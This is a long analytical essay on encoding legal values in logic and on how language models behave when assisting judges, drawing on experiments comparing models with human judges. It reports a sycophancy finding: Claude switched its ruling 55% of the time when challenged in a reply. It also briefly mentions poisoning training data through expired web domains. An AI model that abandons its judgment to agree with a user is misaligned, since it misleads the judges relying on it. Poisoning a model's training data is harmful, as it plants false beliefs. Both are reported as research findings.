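The law may restrict the most direct way to reduce a racial disparity. In the United States, separate thresholds for Black and white defendants would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that courts apply under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count this as a point in favor of a single threshold. Separate thresholds would not be exempt from the test even if the county adopted them to undo a disparity caused by biased policing.

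American law also recognizes discrimination that involves no racial classification. In employment, housing and lending, a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others can be unlawful unless there is a good business reason for it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that this doctrine, called disparate impact, does not cover every decision, but they think vendors that supply scores to courts should have to make reasonable efforts to reduce proven disparities.

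How the designer uses race may matter a great deal. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that using race to decide which other facts belong in a model does not necessarily count as treating people differently by race. For example, a designer might use race to discover that housing stability predicts reoffending well for white defendants but badly for Black ones, and then drop that input for everyone. The finished model would not take a defendant's race as an input.

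Cofone and Khern-am-nuai add that correcting a score need not count as affirmative action, because the software makes the disparity worse. In their data, Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label, and a standard model trained on those data increased the ratio to about 2.7 in its predictions. The argument is reasonable for the part of the disparity that the model added, but they estimate that this was only about a fifth. The rest was already in the data, so a court could still see removing it as a racial preference. Wu and colleagues list "latent affirmative action" among the main criticisms of fairness constraints.

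Removing race from the finished score is therefore legally safer. But achieving exact equality with the least loss of public safety generally requires separate thresholds, so a designer who must use one threshold will usually have to accept either a remaining gap or a larger loss of public safety.

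## Writing legal rules and values in logic

A county can state a cap on error rates as a number, but it cannot do the same for the duty to hear a defendant before jailing him, or for the reasons behind that duty. The oldest approach in AI and law is to write duties and values as statements from which a program can draw conclusions. TAXMAN, one of the first projects in the field, aimed to generate both the majority and dissenting opinions in a 1920 tax case, according to *Arguing About Cases as Practical Reasoning* by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney.

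### Duties and exceptions

Deontic logic adds operators to ordinary logic for acts that are obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). An act is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

Suppose a statute forbids judges to detain anyone without a hearing, and a later emergency order obliges them to detain rioters before any hearing. A programmer would write the statute as F(detain without a hearing) and the order as O(detain without a hearing). In standard deontic logic the two contradict each other, so the program can report the conflict before a judge encounters it. But the program can't resolve the conflict, and if it kept reasoning from both rules, it could prove any conclusion, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

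Most legal rules also have exceptions, which call for defeasible rules. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion unless a stated exception applies or a stronger rule supports the opposite conclusion. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues use the example of John, who has bought something. Their rule is that a buyer becomes the owner unless he bought in bad faith. Given only the purchase, a program using this rule concludes that John is the owner. If someone adds that he knew the goods were stolen, the program withdraws that conclusion. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where a new fact never removes a conclusion that already follows.

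A programmer can also rank the rules. Lawyers generally let a special law, such as a consumer protection act, override a general one, such as a trade act. But Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a special law often keeps parts of the general law, sometimes with changes. The programmer therefore can't simply rank all special provisions above the general ones.

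### Letting values settle a conflict

Exceptions and rankings of rules help only with conflicts that somebody foresaw. For other conflicts, Trevor Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* proposed looking at the values behind the arguments. For example, one person may want higher income tax because it promotes equality, while another opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still disagree about which value matters more.

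In Bench-Capon's system, each argument promotes one value, and the programmer records which arguments attack which. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacking argument does. Bench-Capon calls the people who share a ranking of values an audience.

The famous property case *Pierson v Post*, which New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided in 1805, shows how this works. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on waste land. Pierson saw the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, but the higher court reversed the judgment.

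Justice Tompkins, writing for the majority, held that pursuit alone did not make the fox Post's property. A hunter had to seize the animal, trap it or mortally wound it without giving up the chase. Tompkins wanted a clear rule because ownership by pursuit would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Justice Livingston dissented, arguing that foxes killed farmers' poultry and that nobody would keep hounds and chase a fox all day if a "saucy intruder" could take it at the end.

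To encode the dispute, a programmer would go through these steps:

1. Write down the arguments. Post should have the fox because he had nearly caught it after a long chase. Pierson should have it because only capture gives ownership.
2. Attach a value to each. Post's argument promotes reward for effort, and Pierson's promotes certainty.
3. Record the attacks. Each argument attacks the other, since only one man can own the fox.
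4. Rank the values and see which attacks succeed.

| Ranking | Post's attack on Pierson's argument | Pierson's attack on Post's argument | Who gets the fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty above reward for effort | Fails | Succeeds | Pierson |
| Reward for effort above certainty | Succeeds | Fails | Post |
| No ranking | Succeeds | Succeeds | Either answer is defensible |

The facts are the same in every row. Reversing the order of the two values is enough to reverse the outcome.

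Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to derive one ruling for Pierson and another for Post. In the proof for Pierson, legal stability outranks the mere will to possess a wild animal. In the proof for Post, economic efficiency and the hunter's will together outrank stability. But the proof for Post also assumes that he was a professional hunter and that a fox under such hot pursuit no longer roams free, so the change in values isn't the only reason the result changed. Each proof shows that the ruling follows from its premises, but the judges disagreed about the premises.

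An argument can also fail because its facts are wrong, however the values are ranked. Atkinson and colleagues represent Tompkins and Livingston as software agents with different beliefs and values, then add two later critics. One, named after the novelist Anthony Trollope, doubts that hunting reduces the number of foxes. In Trollope's novel *The American Senator*, a farmer who poisons a fox outrages the local hunters, who want foxes kept alive for sport. If hunting protects foxes, Livingston's argument about poultry fails even for someone who shares his values. The other critic, named after a British member of parliament, opposes hunting because it is cruel, a value that neither judge mentioned.

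### When the ranking makes no difference

Bench-Capon's main result is that some arguments survive under every ranking. He illustrates this with Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin by accident, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and uses some of her insulin. The table leaves out one of his arguments, but the omission doesn't affect the result.

| Argument | Value | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
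| Hal may take the insulin to save his life | Life | The rule against endangering others |
| Taking it endangers Carla | Life | Hal's claim that he may take it |
| Hal must replace it | Property | Hal's claim, and the argument about danger to Carla |
| Nobody should die because he is too poor to pay | Life | The duty to replace it |
| Nobody may save himself by endangering someone else | Life | The plea of poverty |

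If property ranks first, the plea of poverty can't defeat the duty to replace the insulin, so Hal has to replace it. If life ranks first, the danger to Carla defeats Hal's claim that he may take the insulin. Nothing then defeats the rule against endangering others, and that rule defeats the plea of poverty, so Hal again has to replace the insulin. People who disagree about whether life or property ranks first can therefore agree on the ruling.

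The result depends on Carla needing insulin. If she were a pharmacist who didn't need it, Hal could take the insulin without paying under a ranking that put life first, but not under one that put property first. A court could use this kind of analysis to find out whether it needs to settle a dispute about values.

### Finding the ranking in past cases

A programmer can look for a ranking of values in precedent instead of inventing one. *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, by Bench-Capon and Sartor, describes cases by factors, which are features that favor one side, and each factor promotes a value. When factors favor both sides, the court's ruling suggests that the winner's values outranked the loser's.

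They apply the method to *Pierson* and two English cases. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, the defendant fired guns to scare ducks away from a pond where the plaintiff caught them for a living. In *Young v. Hitchens*, one commercial fisherman slipped through the gap in another's closing net and took the fish.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
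| *Pierson* | None | Plaintiff had no possession | Defendant |
| *Keeble* | Earning his living, on his own land | Plaintiff had no possession | Plaintiff |
| *Young* | Earning his living | Plaintiff had no possession, defendant was also earning his living | Defendant |

The possession factor promotes certainty, because a clear rule discourages lawsuits, and the livelihood factor promotes productive work. The court in *Keeble* therefore seems to have ranked productive work above certainty. But Young lost, even though he should also have won under that ranking.

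There are two ways to repair the theory. Perhaps Keeble won only because he was both earning his living and on his own land, in which case certainty may still outrank productive work alone. Or perhaps productive work ranks higher, but Hitchens was working too, so certainty decided the case. Both repairs fit all three cases but give opposite answers for a man who makes his living catching ducks on common land, since he loses under the first and wins under the second. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest preferring theories that explain more cases, contain no contradictions and use fewer factors, but people can still disagree about which theory these tests favor.

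The choice of factors matters just as much. *Pierson* reveals no ranking here only because the table omits the long chase as a factor in Post's favor. If the programmer included it, the same case would show that the court ranked certainty above reward for effort.

### Tests that do not come from past behavior

Even a perfect reconstruction of what courts have valued would not show what they ought to value. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) aim to keep these questions separate by deriving ethical tests from philosophical principles and using observation only to find out whether an action passes. They write the tests in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity.

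Each test applies to an action plan, which consists of an act, A, and the agent's reasons for it, C. The generalization test, which descends from Kant's, is:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

In words, agent a must be able to believe rationally (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (P) for everyone to act this way when the reasons apply, while the reasons still apply to a, who still acts on them. Their example is a man who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone did the same, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan would fail.

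None of their examples involves a court, but the test also applies to judges. Suppose a judge signs AI drafts without reading them because appeal judges will assume she has read them. If all judges did this, appeal judges would stop assuming it, and she would no longer have that reason to sign drafts unread.

The utility test requires an act to produce at least as much total expected benefit as any alternative that passes the other two tests. The autonomy test forbids acts that the agent must believe are incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Stopping unethical conduct does not count as a violation.

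Logic alone cannot determine whether shops would add security, which acts bring the most benefit or what other people plan to do. Kim and colleagues leave these questions to observation and machine learning. Surveys of what people value can also be evidence, for instance about what other drivers expect, but they can't supply the principles.

The autonomy test is hard to apply to the burglary defendant. Jail is incompatible with his plans to go to work and see his daughter. It might be justified to stop him from committing another burglary, but nobody knows whether he will try. The test doesn't specify how sure the judge must be, so she still has to choose a threshold.

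The test also depends on what is possible, not on how likely it is. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who can save a pedestrian only by braking hard in front of a car that is following closely. Braking passes because the driver can believe that a crash might not happen, "even if this is improbable". It would apparently pass even if injury to the other driver were nearly certain. The utility test could take the odds into account, but it isn't used in their example because braking is the only option that passes the autonomy test.

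### What a written ranking gains and loses

Writing values in logic lets people see them and argue about them. A court could work out how the New Orleans grid weighs missed hearings against a warning of violence only by comparing its cells, whereas a line of logic can state directly that certainty outranks reward for effort. A defendant's lawyer can object to that line, a legislature can reverse it, and court staff can rerun old cases to see which results would change.

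But a simple ranking doesn't account for how much of each value is at stake. In Bench-Capon's basic system, an argument for a lower value can never defeat one for a higher value, so if certainty ranks higher, a tiny gain in it would outweigh a year of somebody's work. Judges sometimes correct a rule that produces such a result, but a program can do so only if someone has written the exception.

Rankings of values also change with the situation. Benzmüller and colleagues model *Conti v. ASPCA*, in which a man caught an escaped parrot and the court let its original owner keep it. For wild animals, they rank the stability that comes from possession above the will to possess. For domestic animals, they rank the owner's reliance and responsibility above the finder's possession. Ranking values by situation is closer to how courts reason, but somebody has to write a ranking for every kind of situation.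 Benzmüller and colleagues also acknowledge that realistic models need better ways to handle conflicting norms.

Vague words are a deeper problem. Linna and Linna list general clauses such as "reasonableness" among the main obstacles for AI in judging. A programmer who doesn't want to fix the meaning in advance can have a person decide each time whether the word applies. Markou (2026) argues in *Engineered Autopoiesis* that replacing legal judgment with computation moves discretion into choices such as which features to record and how to handle exceptions. The proof for Post, for example, depends partly on someone deciding that a fox chased by hounds is not "free-roaming".

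New facts can defeat even a precise rule. Suppose a programmer had encoded *Pierson* as "whoever first takes hold of a wild animal owns it". In *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), a whaler harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, where another man found and sold it. Local custom required the finder to report the whale and entitled him only to a fee, and the court ruled for the whaler. The program would have awarded the whale to the finder because its rule did not include the custom.

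Encoding is also slow. *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, needed 24 arguments to represent seven disputes about animals. Benzmüller and colleagues had to state even that a fox is an animal and that if one party possesses a thing, the other does not.

### Combining language models with logic

Language models could do much of this work. Linna and Linna cite recent research that uses them to translate legal texts into deontic logic. They also discuss neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks, such as language models, with explicit rules. In one design, a model drafts the rules and lawyers check them. In another, people write the rules and the model identifies which factors are present in each case file. A mistake in a rule can affect every case, whereas misreading a file affects only that case.

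The logic program will not detect either kind of mistake. If a statute provides that a court "may" detain someone who misses a hearing, and the model translates this as an obligation, the program will reason validly from the mistranslated rule and recommend detention every time.

Accuracy figures for legal AI may measure the wrong ability. Markou cites models by Aidid and Alarie that predict outcomes in one area of US tax law with more than 90% accuracy. Those models learn from past results, so the figure doesn't show how well a system translates a statute into logic or applies it. Linna and Linna examine what judicial AI would have to do but don't test how reliably it does so. To test a combined system, a court could have lawyers independently encode the same provisions as the system, compare the two versions line by line, and run both on decided cases.

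The court would need very high accuracy on each provision. If a model translates 95% of provisions correctly, its errors are independent, and a ruling depends on ten provisions, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. At 99% accuracy, all ten will be right about 90% of the time. Some errors won't change the ruling, but the parties can't know which ones without checking.

Linna and Linna conclude that current techniques help with narrow problems but not with tasks that require discretion and transparent, justifiable reasoning. They recommend starting with simple cases. Language models have improved since they wrote, which should make translation into logic more accurate, but no translation can supply a meaning the legislature left open. A child support formula is a sensible place to begin, because a parent who doubts the result can check it with a calculator.

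## Giving values to language models that assist judges

A court that adopts a language model gets values that nobody on its staff wrote down, whereas a programmer who encodes a case in logic has to state which value takes priority. The language model's values come from its training text, the developer's choices, and what the court and the judge type in, so the court has only partial control over them.

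### Where a model's values come from

Values reach a language model in five layers:

1. Training data. This includes judgments, textbooks and online arguments about both. Outsiders can tamper with this layer. At a panel that Harvard Law School reported on, a speaker described research by Google computer scientists on how someone could plant a false fact in a model by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains and uploading doctored photos to them.
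2. The developer's published principles. Some developers publish a document on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It covers matters such as what to refuse and whose instructions take priority.
3. Further training. The developer rewards answers that fit its principles or that human raters prefer. The principles shape the model's behavior only as far as this training works.
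4. The court's standing instructions. The court's software adds this text to every conversation. It might tell the model never to assess whether a witness is honest.
5. The judge's prompt. This is her question and whatever she pastes in with it. The Brazilian judge who gives Gemini his usual legal positions is working at this layer.

A court writes only the fourth layer, but it can make rules about the fifth and read the second before buying a model. It can influence the first three layers only through its choice of model, unless it further trains an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. That training would require specialist staff.

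A court's choice of model can greatly affect the advice it gets. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study that he and a colleague ran at Filevine, a legal software company. They collected 158,388 answers from five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can get full compensation. With no special role in the prompt, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated when breaking the contract would pay, so they probably differed in values rather than arithmetic. Many utilitarians would agree with GPT-5, while someone who thinks promises are binding would agree with Claude. A small claims court that bought either model might adopt a position on this question without knowing it.

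In the same study, the effect of a standing instruction varied by model. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and had no effect on GPT-5's. An instruction that a court has tested on one model may therefore have the opposite effect on another. The models were advising businesses rather than deciding cases, so the figures may not apply to courts.

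### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or to the justice of the result. Legal realists say that judges are often influenced by both, whatever reasons they give in their opinions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether GPT-4o behaves more like a formalist or a realist.

They reused an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding crimes that another army committed. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his aid specifically at those crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that required this proof, which pointed to reversing the conviction, and half received one that did not require it. The defendant was either a Croat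 who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The sympathetic defendant's remorse had no bearing on the legal question, but the judges were more likely to rule for him, and on average they gave the precedent little weight. Law students in a later experiment followed the precedent more closely and were less influenced by sympathy, and GPT-4o's decisions resembled theirs.

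*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a car accident case instead of a war crimes appeal, which few federal judges ever hear. Klerman and Spamann had already given the accident case to 61 federal judges. In it, a passenger suffers severe injuries, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

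In half the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state in which the accident happened. In the other half, she sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

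This gave eight versions, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each of them 25 times. It applied the correct law in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. They also ran seven other models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
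| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 got half the cases right because it always chose the state where the two people lived. That choice was correct in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, which shows that a model can answer consistently without following the law it was given.

GPT-5's 100% figure also comes from only eight versions of one dispute, with all the relevant law provided. It doesn't show how often the model would be right on other questions, or when it had to find the law itself. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, running one model many times is more like questioning the same person repeatedly than like polling many judges.

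### Were the judges wrong?

The judges' departures from the law follow a pattern, which we can work out from Posner and Saran's results. Each row below covers about 15 judges and weights the sympathetic-passenger and sympathetic-driver versions equally, so the rows do not average exactly 52%.

| Court | Accident in | Correct damages | Judges who applied the correct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | $750,000 | 88% |
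| Wyoming | Kansas | $250,000 | 67% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | $750,000 | 65% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | $250,000 | 26% |

In both courts, judges were less likely to follow the law when it required the cap, and the difference was larger under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, and that the standard let them avoid doing so. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and the Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the experiment, because the cap violated the right to a jury trial.

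Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure was an error. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, including where the injury happened. One judge reasonably chose Kansas because the passenger was treated there and the driver had rented the car there. In Wyoming, where the correct answer is much clearer, the judges were right about 77% of the time if each version counts equally. That is still well below GPT-5's score, but it is a fairer comparison than 52%. Some of the remaining errors were probably simple mistakes, such as mixing up where the passenger lived.

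Deontologists can see GPT-5's record as fidelity to duty. Judges swear to apply the law, and the driver is entitled to the same law as everyone else. A judge who thinks the cap is unconstitutional should say so openly, so that a higher court can review her reasons. If she instead describes a Kansas accident as a Nebraska one, or stretches the standard to reach the damages she wants, she deceives the parties. But this defense of formalism depends on the law being clear. Where the standard leaves a choice, a model that always chooses the state where both people live is following a policy that its developer had no authority to set.

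A utilitarian would judge this behavior by its effects across thousands of court cases. Predictable rulings help insurers set prices and help people settle without a trial. But Posner and Saran note that judges' departures from formal rules may help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance. If so, a court system that never departed from a bad rule might keep it for longer. Neither experiment measured these effects.

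Virtue ethicists might be troubled that GPT-4o resembled the students. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But experienced judges are not always wise. In the war crimes appeal, they let a man's later remorse influence their decision about his guilt, when a wise judge would have considered it only at sentencing. Their dislike of the cap is easier to defend, because it concerned what an injured person deserves, whether or not the judges liked her.

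### Can a prompt change this?

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited. Tech.co's *Study* reports that they also taught it about legal realism and urged it to think about justice beyond the law. None of this worked. Even when GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

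They offer two main explanations. One is that the model learned what they call the "official story" from its training data, because judges write opinions as if the law alone decided the case. The other is that the developer trained it to respect the rule of law. The difference matters to a court because it could ask a developer to change its training but can't change how judges have written for centuries. In the car accident case, GPT-4o and both Llama models avoided the cap to some extent, as the judges did, which is a small clue that the view that caps are unjust is somewhere in the training data. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no sign of avoiding the cap. Later training may have removed the tendency, but this is far from proof because newer models also reason better.

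*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found that prompts can change a model's approach, but not in a way that helps much. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In the cases they decided, a legal rule conflicted with a just result in the particular case. People balanced the two. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law.

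Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect, although both influenced people. The models became somewhat less rigid when prompted either to consider the parties' sympathetic features or to predict what judges would decide rather than decide the case themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people. Similar prompts failed in the war crimes appeal, so their effect probably depends on the case and the model.

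A court that wants balanced advice therefore can't rely on asking for it. A single phrase in its standing instructions might move the model from one extreme to the other, and the judge may not know the phrase is there. Leaving values out of the instructions doesn't make the model neutral either. In the main car accident experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 only that it was a federal judge and what it had to decide, and it was still completely formalist.

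A language model's default position can be a moral view as well as a legal one. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page about Katz's research, describes experiments in which one party to a contract faced hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as right in principle, not merely as the law.

### Does agreeing with the average judge show accuracy?

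A court may care less about these differences if a model gives more accurate sentences than judges do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal-Ayal et al., 2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. The models and judges sentenced the offenders in the same two fictional cases, which involved rape and violence. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: with a bare request, with examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

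The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. This is an advantage because the judges all read the same files, so differences between offenders can't explain the variation in their sentences. If one judge gives four years and another gives eight for the same crime, the offender's punishment depends partly on luck. Utilitarians can object that this makes the law less predictable, and deontologists can object that equal crimes deserve equal punishment.

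The claim about accuracy is weaker. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models were closer to it than the judges typically were. The researchers argue that a model that passes this test is also closer than the judges typically are to any plausible correct sentence, but this doesn't follow. Suppose three judges give four, six and eight years, and a model always gives seven. The model is one year from the average, while the judges are about 1.3 years from it on average. But if the correct sentence is four years, the model is off by three years and the judges by an average of two.

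| Average distance from | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' average, 6 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| The correct sentence, if it is 4 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| The correct sentence, if it is 8 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The model passes the test, but whether it is more accurate depends on the correct sentence, which nobody knows. The argument does work for a model that always gives exactly six years, the judges' average. Whatever the correct sentence is, that model is no further from it than the judges are on average. A model that is only closer to the average than most judges are doesn't have this guarantee.

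A program that printed "six years" without reading the file would also pass. The study used only two cases, so it provides little evidence about whether the models respond properly when the facts change. The benchmark also includes any mistake that most judges share, so, like a model trained on past sentences, it can't show what an offender deserves. A virtue ethicist would add that the judge furthest from the average may have noticed something the others missed.

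### When the better advocate wins

Judges have to be open to argument without simply rewarding the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the quality of advocacy changes a model's decision. The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acting as advocates wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty other model setups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, then picked a winner.

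The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if advocacy made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis call the right amount of persuadability a political question, and they don't conclude that models are too persuadable to judge cases. They didn't test human judges, whom a good lawyer may sway just as much.

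Some persuasion is clearly proper, because the right to be heard means little if nothing a party argues can change the result. According to Suttle and Lillis, a good judge neither gives in to every argument nor stubbornly refuses to move. It therefore matters what persuaded the models. Legal content played some part, because advocate models given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat copies of themselves without it, though usually by a small margin. But two law graduates who rated the arguments didn't rate GPT-4o as poorly as the judge models did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human experts' ratings are not a very firm standard here.

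A judge model can also seem firm because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. A court that compared models only by how much the quality of the advocate affected them might therefore prefer a worse model. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was among the least affected when Suttle and Lillis limited its reasoning. But reversing the order of the parties changed its decision 58% of the time, and it switched 82% of the time when given only the argument against its first view. With limited reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision about 11% of the time in both tests.

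When large open-weight models acted as judges, the stronger advocate won about 64–70% of the time, compared with 60–63% for large closed models. This is a drawback of open-weight models, which courts may prefer for security and could train further themselves. Courts that choose them to gain more control over the model's values may therefore also give more influence to the party with the better lawyer.

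Suttle and Lillis asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude reached the opposite result 11% of the time when the argument came in a fresh conversation, but changed its answer 55% of the time when the same legal content came as a reply to its first answer. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 didn't show this tendency, and changed its answer less often when the argument came as a reply. If a model comes to agree with a judge after she pushes back, she has learned very little about whether she is right. She would do better to start a new conversation and give the model both sides' arguments.

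A utilitarian would consider a system's openness to strong arguments useful if those arguments bring out facts and law the judge would have missed, and harmful if money mostly buys better style. AI could narrow the gap between richer and poorer parties, since a tenant with no lawyer can use a strong model to write her argument. A deontologist would object if a party lost because of the other side's prose, even if the system made fewer mistakes overall.

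### Three prompts for one eviction

Suppose a statute says that a court must order eviction if a tenant doesn't pay overdue rent within 14 days of a written notice. A landlord tapes the notice to the door of a cleaner with two children while she is in the hospital. She pays everything she owes on day 16. He still wants her out, because he can charge a new tenant more. A judge who wants help could write any of these prompts:

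- Rule-first: "Apply the statute and binding precedent to these facts. Ignore the parties' circumstances unless the law makes them relevant. If the law leaves the judge a choice, say so."
- Outcome-first: "Estimate how eviction and refusal would each affect the tenant, her children, the landlord, and other landlords and tenants. Recommend whichever does the most good overall."
- Character-based: "Reason as a fair, patient and experienced housing judge would. Say what she would notice, what she would ask the parties, and how she would decide."

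The experiments let us predict the effect of the rule-first prompt most confidently. A model like GPT-5 would almost always recommend eviction, regardless of the tenant's illness and children. If the statute said "may" instead of "must", many human judges would probably use that discretion to let her stay. The prompt tells the model to point out such discretion, but the car accident results suggest that it might instead treat the usual outcome as required.

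With the outcome-first prompt, the model would probably recommend letting her stay. The closest evidence is that Katz and Zamir's instruction to decide by justice led models to disregard legal rules, so the model might ignore the word "must". This prediction is less certain, because doing the most good is not the same as doing justice. A utilitarian could even favor eviction if strict deadlines made landlords more willing to rent to poor tenants. Adding "within the law" to the prompt could make the model recommend eviction every time again, because the statute allows only one result once the deadline has passed.

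None of these experiments tested a character-based prompt. Requests to act more like real judges had no effect on GPT-4o, Katz and Zamir's models became only a little less rigid when they predicted judges' decisions, and the attorney role in Rizner's study had opposite effects on different models. The most likely result is an eviction worded more kindly, with large differences between models. The most useful part of this prompt is the request for questions. A patient judge would ask when the tenant first saw the notice. If the 14 days run from when she received it, she may have paid on time, and the judge could let her stay without departing from the statute. A model given the rule-first prompt could miss this, because that prompt asks it to apply the law to the facts it has.

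These predictions come from experiments in which the newest models were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. In the car accident case, the two most advanced models were also the most formalist, but that is only one case, and further training could change the pattern. A court would have to test its own prompts on the exact model it uses, and test them again whenever the developer updates it.

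Since models seem to balance law and justice badly, a court could stop asking them to. It could run the rule-first and outcome-first prompts in separate conversations and use a third only to request the questions a careful judge would put to the parties. The judge would then get all three answers without a combined recommendation. Quebec's courts would still advise against this, because the first two prompts are requests for legal analysis or a result. A court that allows it should at least have the judge write down her own view first. In this case, the first answer might be to evict, the second not to, and the third might include a question about the date the tenant came home from the hospital.

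## Leaving room for a judge's practical wisdom and mercy

The legislature that gave tenants 14 days to pay was probably thinking of people who are at home to read the notice, but the cleaner in the eviction case was in the hospital. Equity means correcting a general rule where applying it to a particular case would be unjust. Language models that stick rigidly to rules are bad at this, so a court that values equity has to protect the judge's ability to provide it.

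### Aristotle on equity and experience

Aristotle's chapter *Of equity* explains why even a good law sometimes needs correcting. A law has to be written in general terms, but no general statement is right about every case. The legislator therefore writes what holds for most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. Better drafting can't solve this, because the problem comes from the variety of human affairs. In an exceptional case, the right correction is the one the legislator would have made if he had been present. Aristotle compares this kind of correction to the lead ruler that some builders used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

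Equity in this sense is narrower than sympathy. The judge has to ask what the legislature would have provided for a tenant in the hospital, and she may not like the answer. If legislators had debated an exception for illness and voted it down, the law would have no gap for her to fill.

Mercy goes further, because it means being more lenient than the law requires even when the rule fits the case. Aristotle says that an equitable person takes less than his due even though the law is on his side, as a landlord might by accepting late rent. Similarly, a judge shows mercy when she gives an offender a lighter sentence than he deserves, if the law allows it.

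Both depend on practical wisdom. In *The Intellectual Virtues*, Aristotle observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians but lack practical wisdom, because it concerns particular situations, which people learn about only through experience. He compares practical wisdom to perception. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that we should respect the unproved opinions of experienced and prudent people as much as their proofs.

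Courts owe people reasons, but an experienced judge may see that a defendant is frightened rather than defiant before she can say how she knows. A system that counts only what she can justify in writing will lose some of that knowledge. But prejudice also feels like seeing clearly, so accepting all her impressions will let in some bias.

### Solum's virtuous judge

The legal theorist Lawrence Solum turned these ideas into a theory of judging. His summary, Legal Theory Lexicon's *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2004), begins with faults that nobody wants in a judge, such as corruption, cowardice and foolishness, then identifies the virtues that prevent them. The last column of the table adds some ways AI might affect each virtue.

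| Virtue | What it means for a judge | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
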